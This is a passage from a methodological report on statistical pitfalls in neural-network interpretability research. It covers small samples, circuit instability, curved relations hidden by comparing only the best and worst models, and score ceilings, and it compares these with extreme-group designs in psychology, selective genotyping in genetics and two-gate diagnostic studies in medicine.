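Some recent studies use the correct unit of analysis. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) reports many interventions on each network but counts only seeds as independent. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, made 320 calls to two language models to compare two ways of formatting instructions. The random assignment took place in 16 blocks of calls, so the analysis treats the experiment as 16 coin flips. These have 65,536 possible outcomes, which allows far smaller p-values than the 252 splits of ten models.

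The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the prompt as its unit and averages the two or three answers to each prompt before any test. That suits a claim about how particular models respond to prompts in general. A claim about what distinguishes good models from bad ones has to generalize to new models, so testing it requires a sample of models.

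### Pilot effects that shrank

Interpretability researchers rarely repeat a comparison with more models, but some have repeated an experiment on one model with more prompts. The exaggeration works the same way in both cases. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tested whether directions in a language model's activations control how empathetic its answers are. Other language models rated the answers, usually on a scale from 1 to 7.

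In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of a direction for sharing another person's feelings fell from +1.38 points with 8 prompts to +0.62 with 50 (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 1.26) and was no longer significant. In Gemma-2-9b, removing a direction for understanding another person's situation lowered the rating by 0.53 with 15 prompts and by 0.40 with 50.

The Gemma effect persisted, with an interval from −0.51 to −0.30, but its first estimate was probably too large. Jisun had removed three directions in each of three models, and this was the largest of the nine effects and the only one retested with 50 prompts. An effect picked for its size is usually smaller when measured again, just as the top scorers in a pool usually score lower on new test images. Jisun reports that every effect retested with a larger sample shrank, and gives the estimate from the largest sample in each case.

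A larger sample may change a study's conclusion as well as the estimated size of an effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes experiments on refusal in the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The experiments copied activations between the two requests in a matched pair, either in full or only the part that lay along directions associated with moral content. With 11 pairs, the conclusion was that refusal depends on features outside those directions. With 23 pairs, copying the moral part alone had a measurable effect on refusal, about a third as large as the effect of the full copy, and the conclusion became that the moral part transfers less than the full copy.

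The second analysis used a larger sample and also compared the sizes of the effects directly. The first conclusion had relied on one effect being large enough to detect while another was not, which Reblitz-Richardson calls a fallacy because it mistakes a difference in statistical power for a difference in kind. A later experiment that varied the number of copied directions replaced the second conclusion as well. The case therefore cannot show how much of the first error came from having only 11 pairs, but it does show how easily a difference of degree can look like a yes-or-no finding in a small sample.

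### How much a circuit varies within one model

A researcher needs to know how much a circuit varies when the model stays the same before attributing a difference in circuits to model quality. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters, on three simple language tasks. They drew 100 new sets of inputs by sampling from the original set with replacement (the bootstrap), and searched for the circuit again with each set.

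They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For bootstrap samples, the index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 at this value. The index was higher, at about 0.80, when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample repeats some inputs and contains only about 63 percent of the distinct ones, so each circuit is based on less information.

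Part of the variation comes from the model itself. The researchers also computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. These measurements compare different inputs to a fixed model, so differences between seeds would add further variation.

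Choices that seem unimportant can matter as much as the inputs. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the order in which a standard method visited the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem in a control experiment that removed randomly chosen heads from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The first random choice gave a result of 36 percent, the highest of the nine tried, while the eight that followed averaged 8 percent.

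Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, which their own circuits did not reach on average. They found an index of 0.56 between circuits from a single model, so the same index between the circuits of a good model and a bad one would not show that the two models solve the task differently.

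## Relations that the two ends cannot show

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the internal measure changes linearly with the score. If the real relation bends, jumps or reverses, comparing the two ends can miss it, no matter how many models each group contains or how reliable the ranking is.

### Five relations and two results

Suppose a researcher scores eight models and compares an internal measure between the two worst and the two best. The table shows five invented relations between the score and this measure, without random scatter.

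| Test accuracy (%) | Steady slope | Threshold | Plateau | Inverted U | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 82 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| 84 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| 86 | 16 | 11 | 21 | 20 | 6 |
| 88 | 18 | 23 | 23 | 20 | 28 |
| 90 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 18 | 26 |
| 92 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 14 | 24 |
| 94 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 8 | 22 |
| Best two minus worst two | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

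In every column but the inverted U, the worst two models average 11 and the best two average 23. The steady slope suggests a property that grows gradually as models improve. The threshold suggests a property that a model either has or lacks, and that appears between 86 and 88 percent accuracy. In the plateau column, the measure rises twice as fast as in the steady slope but stops rising at about 87 percent, so it cannot explain why a model at 94 percent beats one at 88. Comparing only the best and worst models does not show whether or where the measure stops rising.

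With the inverted U, the two groups have identical values of the internal measure. The researcher would conclude that the measure is unrelated to accuracy, although in this example accuracy determines it exactly.

In the last column, the measure falls by one point for each point of accuracy within both clusters, but rises by one point for each point of accuracy from the worst pair to the best. If the clusters came from two training methods, the rise would reflect the difference between the methods, and the better models within each method would have less of the property. The 200 classifiers of Morcos and colleagues also fell into clusters, but the trend within those clusters went in the same direction as the difference between the extremes.

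Fitting only a straight line can hide the shape of a relation even when the researcher has measured all eight models. The line through the two clusters has a slope of +1.3, and the line through the inverted U is flat. A plot of the individual models would show both shapes.

### The assumption of a straight line

The psychologist Quinn McNemar raised this objection to extreme groups in 1960. Citing McNemar, Preacher and colleagues argue that leaving out the part of the range where a bend might be visible essentially forces a straight line on the data. Feldt, who worked out the best size for the two tails, recommended the method "only when the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable". Preacher and colleagues likewise advise against extreme groups whenever a researcher cannot legitimately rule out a curved relation, and they add that researchers who have left out the middle will probably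 never look for one.

Any reason to assume a linear relation must therefore come from outside the comparison, such as from an earlier study of the full range of models. Theory may also help, though it often suggests that the relation is not linear. For example, a probe's accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot keep rising at the same rate as models improve.

A little algebra shows why two averages cannot reveal a curve. Suppose the internal measure follows

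y = a + bx + cx²,

where x is −1 for the worst models, 0 for the middle of the range and 1 for the best. The curvature is c, which is negative for an inverted U. The worst group averages a − b + c and the best averages a + b + c. The difference between them is 2b, whatever the value of c. Their sum is 2(a + c), which does not separate the curvature from a, the height of the curve in the middle. A researcher can find a only by measuring models there.

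McClelland (1999) makes the same point with graphs in *Representative and Efficient Designs*. Measurements are most useful where the predictions of competing explanations differ most. A flat line and a sloping line differ most at the ends, whereas a straight line and a curve that meet at both ends differ most in the middle.

Keeping each model's score, instead of averaging each tail, gives some information about curvature. With the inverted U, the measure rises by 6 points between the two worst models and falls by 6 between the two best, while with the steady slope it rises by 2 in both pairs. But if the internal measure had a standard deviation of 3 points among models with the same score, the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points by chance alone, so a single pair in each tail would not show the shape reliably.

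Wider tails keep more information about curvature. If scores are normally distributed and the relation is a weak parabola, the top and bottom quarters of a pool keep about 63 percent of the pool's information about curvature and 93 percent of its information about the slope. The five best and five worst of 200 models keep only about 8 percent of the information about curvature. These figures depend on the curve being a parabola, because a bump confined to the middle of the score range does not affect either tail.

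### A peak in the middle of training

The PolyPythias language models provide a real example of a measure that rises and then falls, although over training time rather than across a ranking. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech and sentiment, at successive checkpoints. They measured the angle between each probe and the probe for the same property at the next checkpoint. The angle can be at most 90 degrees, and a small angle means the model's representation of the property has barely changed.

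The angle increased until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, then fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training at step 143,000. All five model sizes followed nearly the same path. Comparing only the start and end of training would miss the period when the representations changed fastest.

The peak may not mark a special stage of learning. As van der Wal and colleagues note, the angle roughly follows the learning rate, which is highest near step 2,000. Larger weight updates would produce larger shifts. The saved checkpoints are also close together at first (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and 1,000 steps apart later, so part of the early rise may come from the longer gaps. Comparing only the two ends would not reveal either explanation.

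Agreement between seeds also peaked early. It reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect that the models agreed at first because they all chose the same wrong answers.

### Better language models and human reading times

In research on reading, two groups of studies reached opposite conclusions because they covered different parts of one curve. People read predictable words faster. Psycholinguists estimate how predictable a word is from its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it. They test how well surprisal accounts for the time people spend on each word.

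Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, review the early studies, which found that better language models gave a better fit to reading times. In 2018, for instance, Goodkind and Bicknell reported that the fit improved linearly as perplexity fell. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models on two sets of reading data and found the reverse. Within each family and on both datasets, every improvement in perplexity came with a worse fit.

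The next year, the same researchers connected the two results in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023). They calculated surprisal at many training checkpoints for eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and compared it with the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. For most of the models, the fit was best after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), when there was no clear relation between a model's size and its fit. The fit then declined, and by the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, it was worse for each larger model.

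Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models for 10,000 steps. At the end of training, a two-layer model had the best fit, and both smaller and larger models did worse. When they plotted fit against the logarithm of perplexity, the checkpoints of different-sized models formed one continuous curve.

The result of comparing the best and worst models on this curve would therefore depend on which models were in the pool. In a pool of weak models, the better ones would match human reading more closely, while in a pool of strong models, the better ones would match it less closely. A pool that covered both sides of the peak could show no difference.

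The decline has held up, and researchers have since looked for its cause. Oh and Schuler (2022) found that the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names and overestimated how long they spend on function words, such as conjunctions. Large models are trained on far more text than any person reads, and may predict rare words too well to match human reading times.

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They calculated these statistics from six text collections of up to trillions of tokens and compared them with the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 passages. Probabilities based on the word alone or on one preceding word generally had the highest correlations with reading time. Each additional word of context lowered the correlation.

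They then tested ten Pythia models throughout training. Surprisal almost always matched reading times best at the point in training when it most resembled the simple statistics. For the time readers spend on a word before first leaving it, the relation between this resemblance and the fit was nearly linear. So a relation that is curved when researchers rank models by perplexity can be nearly linear when they use a more relevant measure. The evidence is correlational, because both quantities change together during training and the researchers did not manipulate the resemblance.

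Other recent work questions how general the decline is. It may depend partly on using the model's final layer. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that surprisal from inner layers can fit better, and that shallower layers suit fast measures such as gaze duration. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, raises the possibility that the effect of model size depends on the text's genre. But *The Depth of a Prediction* (November 2026) still treats it as established that larger models in a family fit reading times worse.

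### Seeds that learn different rules

Some pools contain separate kinds of model instead of a continuous range. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit every training example. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler one moves the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

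The researchers trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures. Every model scored 100 percent on new sentences like those in training, so that score could not rank them. But on sentences where the correct rule and a simpler one give different answers, models whose accuracy had been stable during training ended near either 100 or 0 percent. When the data favored one rule, most seeds learned it, but when the mixture was less one-sided, some learned the correct rule and others the simpler one.

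The best and worst models on this second test follow different rules, so an internal comparison may well find a large and genuine difference. Models in the middle were mostly ones whose accuracy had swung up and down during training because they had not settled on either rule. Qin and colleagues saw two clear clusters only after excluding these unstable runs. A researcher who looked only at the two ends might miss this and assume that a model scoring 50 percent has learned half as much grammar as one scoring 100.

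The researchers measured instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. It followed an inverted U, low for models that ended near 0 or 100 percent accuracy and higher for those in between. Someone comparing only the best and worst models would find both groups stable and conclude that stability is unrelated to how well a model generalizes.

Training stability followed the same shape as the variety of training sentences increased. Training was stable with fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, because the models memorized the structures, and with at least 50, because they learned a general rule. Between 5 and 20, it was unstable. An experimenter who had tried only the least and most varied data would have seen no effect on stability, even after setting the variety directly. Comparing only the two ends would also have missed the effect in Leavitt and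 Morcos's selectivity experiment, where accuracy rose and then returned to its original level.

Qin and colleagues studied small models on artificial grammar tasks, and they caution that the findings may not apply to larger models. But the example shows that a gap in the middle of a score distribution can have a cause worth knowing.

### When the score runs out of room

The test itself can also produce a curve. A test has a ceiling if it is so easy that strong models all score close to 100 percent, even when some are much better than others. It has a floor if it is so hard that weak models all score at chance. The PolyPythias models did no better than chance on four of their eight multiple-choice tasks, so any ranking of them on those tasks would have been random.

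Scores also bunch together well before they reach the limit. A common statistical model measures ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Equal steps in ability give accuracies of 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. If an internal measure rises steadily with ability, its plot against accuracy will bend sharply upward as accuracy nears 100 percent. Converting accuracy to log-odds can straighten the curve, but it cannot rank models that all score exactly 100 percent.

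A ceiling can also exaggerate an effect. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same school arithmetic problems in 15 languages. Models did better in languages with more text on the web, and this advantage was smaller for larger models. The narrowing had a coefficient of −0.265 in log-odds. But about a quarter of all scores were above 90 percent, so large models may have had little room to improve in English but plenty in Marathi. That would narrow the gap even if size helped equally in every language.

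To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis without the strongest models. They counted a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

| Models included | Number | Coefficient for the narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | −0.265 |
| Below 95% in English | 29 | −0.205 |
| Below 90% in English | 20 | −0.188 |

Enevoldsen and colleagues judge that the ceiling accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest is genuine. They also removed individual scores above 90 percent instead of whole models and got −0.245. They trust this result less because the method selects data by the outcome under study.

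Removing strong models can also distort the estimate. The researchers point out that the remaining 20 models cover the same range of sizes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. However, only Apertus-70B is above 22 billion. It scored 23 percent in English, against a predicted 75 percent, and averaged 59 percent in the other languages. A large model that does worse in English makes size appear to close the gap, so the remaining −0.188 may be too strong. The ceiling accounts for part of the original estimate, but exactly how much is uncertain.

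### How many middle models to measure

To detect a curve, a researcher compares the average of the middle models with the average of the two ends. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) gives the best allocation for experiments in which the researcher sets the treatment level. Half the cases should go at each end if the relation is a straight line, and half in the middle with a quarter at each end if it is a parabola.

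For a fixed total number of models, the middle is best compared with the ends by placing half the models in the middle and a quarter at each end. If q is the share in the middle, the difference between the middle average and the average of the ends is most precise when q(1 − q) is largest, at q = ½. The other half should be split evenly between the two ends so that a slope does not look like a curve. Only the ends provide information about the slope, and the amount is proportional to 1 − q.

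The next table applies these formulas to twelve models, assuming that models at the same end have the same score. It gives the information from each design as a percentage of the best possible.

| Where the twelve models lie on the score scale | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 6 worst, 6 best | 100% | 0% |
| 5 worst, 2 middle, 5 best | 83% | 56% |
| 4 worst, 4 middle, 4 best | 67% | 89% |
| 3 worst, 6 middle, 3 best | 50% | 100% |
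| 4 worst, 2 a third of the way up, 2 two thirds up, 4 best | 70% | 70% |
| Spread evenly from worst to best | 39% | 49% |

Including even two middle models makes a bend in the relation much easier to detect. For a researcher who cares about both the slope and a possible bend, four models each from the bottom, middle and top is a sensible choice, since it keeps two thirds of the information about the slope and nearly all of the information about curvature.

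A single middle group can still miss a threshold. In the invented table at the start of this section, the models at 86 and 88 percent have the same average, 17, whether the pattern is a steady slope, a threshold or two clusters. List and colleagues give the general rule that a study should have one more level than the highest power in the curve. A parabola therefore needs three levels, and a threshold in the center needs four because it resembles a cubic curve.

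With two groups of middle models, at about 85 and 89 percent accuracy, the internal measure would rise by 12 points from the lower group to the higher one under the threshold, but by only 4 under the steady slope. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers using the design with 4, 2, 2 and 4 models could usually distinguish the two relations, because the 8-point difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. They would be much less likely to detect a weaker threshold.

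Spreading the models evenly is less efficient for both the slope and the parabola. In *Optimal Design in Psychological Research*, McClelland (1997) likewise criticizes designs with many levels and equal numbers at each. However, an even spread can show shapes that nobody predicted. Drawing models at random is usually even less efficient, since most of them lie neither at the ends nor exactly in the middle. McClelland notes in the 1999 essay that random samples from a normal distribution are usually extremely inefficient for detecting curves.

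A researcher who has already measured the five best and five worst models can add to them. With m middle models and a scatter of 3 points, the standard error of the comparison between the middle and the ends is

3 × √(1/10 + 1/m).

This is 2.3 points with two middle models, 1.6 with five, 1.3 with ten and 1.2 with twenty. In the plateau example, the middle models lie 5 points above the line between the ends, so measuring five of them would probably reveal the bend. Measuring more than ten helps little unless the researcher also measures more models at the ends.

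## What carries over from psychology, genetics and medicine

Psychology, genetics and medicine have dealt with these problems for decades, usually because one measurement was cheap and another was expensive. Their experience shows which errors to expect, and geneticists have found a correction that interpretability researchers could apply with almost no extra work.

### Psychology: people chosen by a test score

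Binet's 1900 comparison had most of the features of a modern one. He gave many tests, including reaction time, counting and memory for digits, to the 11 children at the two ends of the class and left out the 21 in between. With tails of this size, a true correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and a test result would appear as about 0.44. Using many tests on only 11 children also made it more likely that some difference would appear by chance.

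The method became routine, and Preacher and colleagues found that psychologists often used it even when they could have tested people across the full range. They advise researchers to justify the design by saying whether they chose it to save money or gain power, and by showing that power would otherwise be low. They advise against measuring everyone and then dropping the middle, and against treating a standardized effect from extreme groups as the population value. Preacher adds that such effects do not belong in meta-analyses.

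They also advise keeping each person's actual score in the analysis instead of replacing it with the label "high" or "low". The labels throw away information and suggest that there are two natural kinds of people. Even where two kinds exist, top and bottom groups of equal size may not match them. If a quarter of a population belongs to the low kind and three quarters to the high kind, at least a quarter of the bottom third must belong to the high kind. The same would happen to a researcher comparing the outer thirds of a pool in which a quarter of the runs had learned a wrong rule.

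Preacher and colleagues calculated the reliability of a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire. It was 0.42 within the middle half of the population and only 0.35 within either outer quarter, because items of medium difficulty are best at telling average people apart. This counts against the argument, made by some psychologists, that extreme groups are justified because scores in the middle are unreliable. A benchmark made up mostly of medium-difficulty questions should likewise rank average models more precisely than it ranks the best ones.

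Clinical psychologists often compare people with a diagnosis to people without one, so their two groups need not be equally extreme. In *Extreme-groups designs in studies of dimensional phenomena*, Fisher, Guha and colleagues (2019) simulated equal and unequal cut-offs and found that including a wide range of scores substantially reduced the inflation. This happens because the scores are less spread out than when both groups are extreme. If the true correlation is 0.30, the range formula gives 0.49 when the top tenth of a pool of models is compared with the bottom tenth, and 0.40 when the top tenth is compared with an equal number of models drawn from the whole lower half.

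The best case for extreme groups comes from research where measurement is expensive. *Anger under Control*, a brain-imaging study of frustration in people with high and low aggression, used small extreme groups because scanning is slow and expensive and the expected effects were small. The researchers acknowledged that their results were limited compared with an analysis of the full range, and that their correlations within each group covered a restricted range, which tends to make correlations too small. A single study can therefore contain both inflated and deflated effects.

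Preacher and colleagues accept extreme groups in pilot studies but warn that the results can create false expectations for the main study. Suppose the five best and five worst of 200 models show a correlation of 0.60 when the true value is 0.30. A researcher who took 0.60 as the true value would calculate that about 20 randomly chosen models give an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. The actual chance with 20 models is about 25 percent, and an 80 percent chance requires about 85 models.

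### Genetics: animals chosen by a trait

Weighing a mouse costs less than reading its DNA. *Power of selective genotyping in genome-wide association studies of quantitative traits* describes selective genotyping as measuring a trait in a large population and genotyping only the individuals far from the average. *Power calculations for selective genotyping in QTL mapping in backcross mice* reports that earlier work had found that genotyping 40 to 50 percent of a population this way gives roughly the same power as genotyping all of it.

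Geneticists usually want to know how much a gene changes the trait they selected on. Interpretability researchers have the same aim when they select models by score and ask how much an internal property adds to the score. Selecting this way exaggerates the slope of score on that property.

A made-up example shows how large the exaggeration can be and how to remove it. Suppose four genes each add 1 gram to a mouse's weight, half of all mice carry each gene, and nothing else affects weight. A researcher weighs 160 mice but genotypes only the 10 lightest and the 10 heaviest.

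| Weight above the minimum (grams) | Mice | Genotyped | Carriers of gene A | Non-carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | No | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | No | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | No | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 10 | 0 |

Among the 20 genotyped mice, carriers of gene A are 4 grams heavier than non-carriers. Across all 160 mice, carriers average 2.5 grams above the minimum and non-carriers 1.5, so the real difference is 1 gram, a quarter of what the genotyped mice suggest.

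The researcher cannot see the last two columns for the 140 mice in the middle, but knows what they weigh. Geneticists use this information through the likelihood, the probability of all the observations for a given size of the gene's effect. They look for the effect that makes it largest. If y is a mouse's weight and g says whether it carries the gene, each mouse contributes one factor to the likelihood:

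- genotyped mouse: P(g) × f(y | g)
- other mouse: P(carrier) × f(y | carrier) + P(non-carrier) × f(y | non-carrier)

Here P(g) is the share of mice with that genotype, which is one half under the rules of inheritance, and f(y | g) is the probability of weight y among mice with that genotype. For an ungenotyped mouse, the formula adds the terms for the two possible genotypes.

A computer can find the best value by repeating three steps:

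1. Start with a guess for the gene's effect.
2. Use the guess to calculate the probability that each ungenotyped mouse is a carrier. With the correct effect of 1 gram, it is 25, 50 or 75 percent for mice at 1, 2 or 3 grams.
3. Count each mouse partly as a carrier and partly as a non-carrier in those proportions, calculate the effect again, and return to step 2 until the answer stops changing.

This removes the bias because the researcher chose the mice by weight alone, and every weight is in the calculation. Among mice of the same weight, those with known genotypes are no different from those without. The mice in the middle also rule out an exaggerated effect. If gene A added 4 grams and the other three genes added 1 gram each, carriers of gene A would weigh 4 to 7 grams more than the minimum, but no mouse is more than 4 grams above it.

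*High resolution mapping of trypanosomosis resistance loci Tir2 and Tir3* studied how long mice survive a parasitic infection. It explains that selective genotyping alone biases the estimated effects upward, and that the program it used avoids this bias by including the ungenotyped animals in the likelihood.

### Entering the scores of models that nobody opened

A researcher who has scored 200 models and examined the internals of ten can apply the same idea, since they already have scores for the other 190. The eight invented classifiers from the start of the report illustrate the calculation. Suppose the researcher switches off units only in the two worst (A and B) and the two best (G and H).

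1. In the four opened models, damage falls by 1 point for each additional point of accuracy. The scatter around that line has a variance of 12.25.
2. The accuracy of all eight models has a variance of 9.75.
3. If the line holds for the whole pool, the damage must have a variance of (−1)² × 9.75 + 12.25 = 22.
4. The change in accuracy per point of damage is therefore −9.75 / 22 = −0.44.

The four opened models alone give −0.58, and measuring all eight gives −0.46. The corrected correlation is −0.67, compared with −0.76 among the four and −0.68 among the eight. This calculation is another form of the range correction, and its result differs slightly because the variances here are divided by the number of models rather than by one less. With so few models, the close agreement between the corrected correlation and the one among all eight is partly luck, and the calculation still assumes a straight-line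 relationship with even scatter.

The correction is harder when the internal property is one a model either has or lacks, such as a particular circuit. Geneticists know from the rules of inheritance that half of the mice in a suitable cross carry a gene. No such rule gives the share of models with a circuit, so a researcher would have to estimate it, preferably after examining the internals of some models from the middle of the performance range.

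*Identification of four novel QTL linked to the metabolic syndrome* started with 397 male mice and genotyped 200 from the two ends of the distributions of fat and liver weight, at 5,215 informative positions in the DNA. (A QTL, or quantitative trait locus, is a stretch of DNA associated with a measurable trait.) It then tested the other 197 mice at only the seven leading positions, to counteract bias in the estimated effects. A search through 144 attention heads could likewise compare all the heads in the extreme models, then measure only the leading few in the whole pool. Those heads would still look somewhat too important, because the final estimate would include the models used to choose them.

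Yilmaz and Bull (2011), in *Are quantitative trait-dependent sampling designs cost-effective*, tested a design suited to the weighted analysis that Kang and colleagues mention. Everyone has some chance of being selected, and people with extreme traits have a larger chance. If a researcher examines every model at the ends of a ranking but only one in ten from the middle, each middle model is counted ten times in the analysis. The researcher then doesn't have to guess what the middle models are like, although a few heavily weighted models can make the estimate unstable.

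Animal breeders often care more about predicting which animals will have good offspring than about the size of a gene's effect. *Genomic selection strategies to overcome genotype by environment interactions* reports that genotyping the best and worst animals, instead of only the best, made such predictions 15 to 81 percent more accurate in earlier work on sheep and 37 to 118 percent more accurate in trout, despite possible bias in the estimates. Examining only a laboratory's best model has the same weakness as genotyping only the best animals, so adding some poor models is an improvement even if the measured difference between good and poor models is the wrong size.

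*Common QTL Affect the Rate of Tomato Seed Germination* points out that plants at the high end tend to have many favorable gene variants and plants at the low end many unfavorable ones, with few mixed cases, so the effect of any single gene is hard to measure. In the invented mouse population, every genotyped carrier of gene A also carries the other three genes. But inheritance shuffles genes that lie far apart independently of each other, so a gene that is much more common in heavy mice probably affects weight itself or lies close to one that does. This advantage does not carry over to interpretability research, because nothing shuffles the internal properties of neural networks. A high learning rate may produce several of them at once, and including the scores of models whose internals were not examined would not separate them.

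### Medicine: severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers measure a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) describes two-gate studies, which recruit these two groups separately. Such studies are easy to organize, but critics have long held that they inflate estimates of accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that the patients tend to be the sickest and the controls the healthiest, while the doubtful cases that make diagnosis difficult are missing.

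Researchers have measured the overstatement with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which separate recruitment made this ratio three times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, tripling its odds ratio from 16 to 48 would make each appear to be about 87 percent.

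They also cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which found that accuracy by this measure was 50 percent higher when researchers did not enroll every eligible patient in turn. When studies compared severe cases with healthy controls, accuracy was an estimated 4.9 times as high, but only five of the 487 studies used that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

The bias can carry over into meta-analyses. *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. Meta-analyses that mixed study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy compared with those that included only realistic series of patients (interval 1.16 to 8.11).

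Results for single diseases are less uniform:

- *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* fits the pattern. For one type of antibody test, studies with separate groups gave a sensitivity of 93.1 percent and a specificity of 99.3 percent, compared with 83.2 and 96.1 percent in studies that were wholly or partly based on ordinary patient groups.
- *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after excluding four studies with separate control groups. But only five studies remained, and the interval for their odds ratio ran from 69 to 1,130, so the comparison could easily miss a threefold bias.
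- *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* found the reverse. AI systems that look for dying bone in the hip had an odds ratio of 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases.

Healthy controls should be the easier ones to classify correctly, so the hip result probably reflects other differences between the studies. Comparisons between studies are observational. The review of 184 studies remains the best single estimate of the bias, but an analysis of 705 studies found no significant effect of this design, and it found substantial variation between subjects. Separate recruitment clearly can exaggerate accuracy a great deal, but dividing a particular study's odds ratio by three is not a valid correction.

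### A probe tested only on the best and worst models

Suppose a researcher has a measure, computed from a network's activations, that correlates at 0.60 with the network's generalization score. The researcher predicts an above-average score whenever the measure is above average. If both are normally distributed, the accuracy of this rule depends heavily on which models the researcher tests it on.

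| Models used for the test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 5 best and 5 worst of 200 | 96% |
| Top and bottom tenths | 90% |
| Whole pool | 70% |
| Middle half | 60% |

The rule is the same in every row. A paper that reported only the first row would make the rule look nearly perfect, although it is only slightly better than guessing for the models whose quality is most in doubt.

Testing a probe on equal numbers of failing and sound runs also hides how often its alarms would be false in practice. Suppose a probe detects 90 percent of failing runs and clears 90 percent of sound ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 90 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 5 percent of runs fail in practice, only 32 percent of its alarms are correct. Similarly, Pavlou and colleagues note that a medical study that fixes the ratio of patients to controls cannot directly measure how likely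 someone with a positive result is to be ill.

Leaving out unclear results has a similar effect. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of heart scans that compared ways of handling unreadable images. Counting them as errors gave an accuracy of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while other approaches, including leaving them out, gave 0.96 to 0.99. An interpretability researcher who drops models with ambiguous circuits may overstate results in the same way.

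Pavlou and colleagues also recommend that whoever interprets the test not know which patients are ill. The same advice applies when people analyze circuits by hand, because someone who knows that a network is the best of 200 may search longer for an elegant mechanism in it.

Medicine still uses the flawed design of comparing extreme groups, but at an early stage. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes small studies with separate groups as a screening step before a larger study of a realistic population. Only a test that can distinguish severe illness from good health warrants the harder trial. Psychologists who defend extreme groups for pilot work follow the same reasoning. Interpretability researchers can likewise abandon a probe after little work if it fails even on the best and worst models, provided they tested enough models to detect a useful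 signal.

### Advantages and limits of neural networks

Interpretability researchers can retrain the same model design with a new seed, and can test a finished model on new questions without fatigue or memory of earlier questions affecting the results. They can therefore measure the noise in a ranking. Psychologists cannot raise a child again with one thing changed, and often have to assume a value for this noise.

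Researchers can also alter a network's internals, much as geneticists can disable a gene in a mouse. Leavitt and Morcos set the selectivity of units during training, and Yang and Park copied representations from good runs into poor ones. Such experiments give their own estimates of the effect, so the inflated contrast that suggested the hypothesis matters much less.

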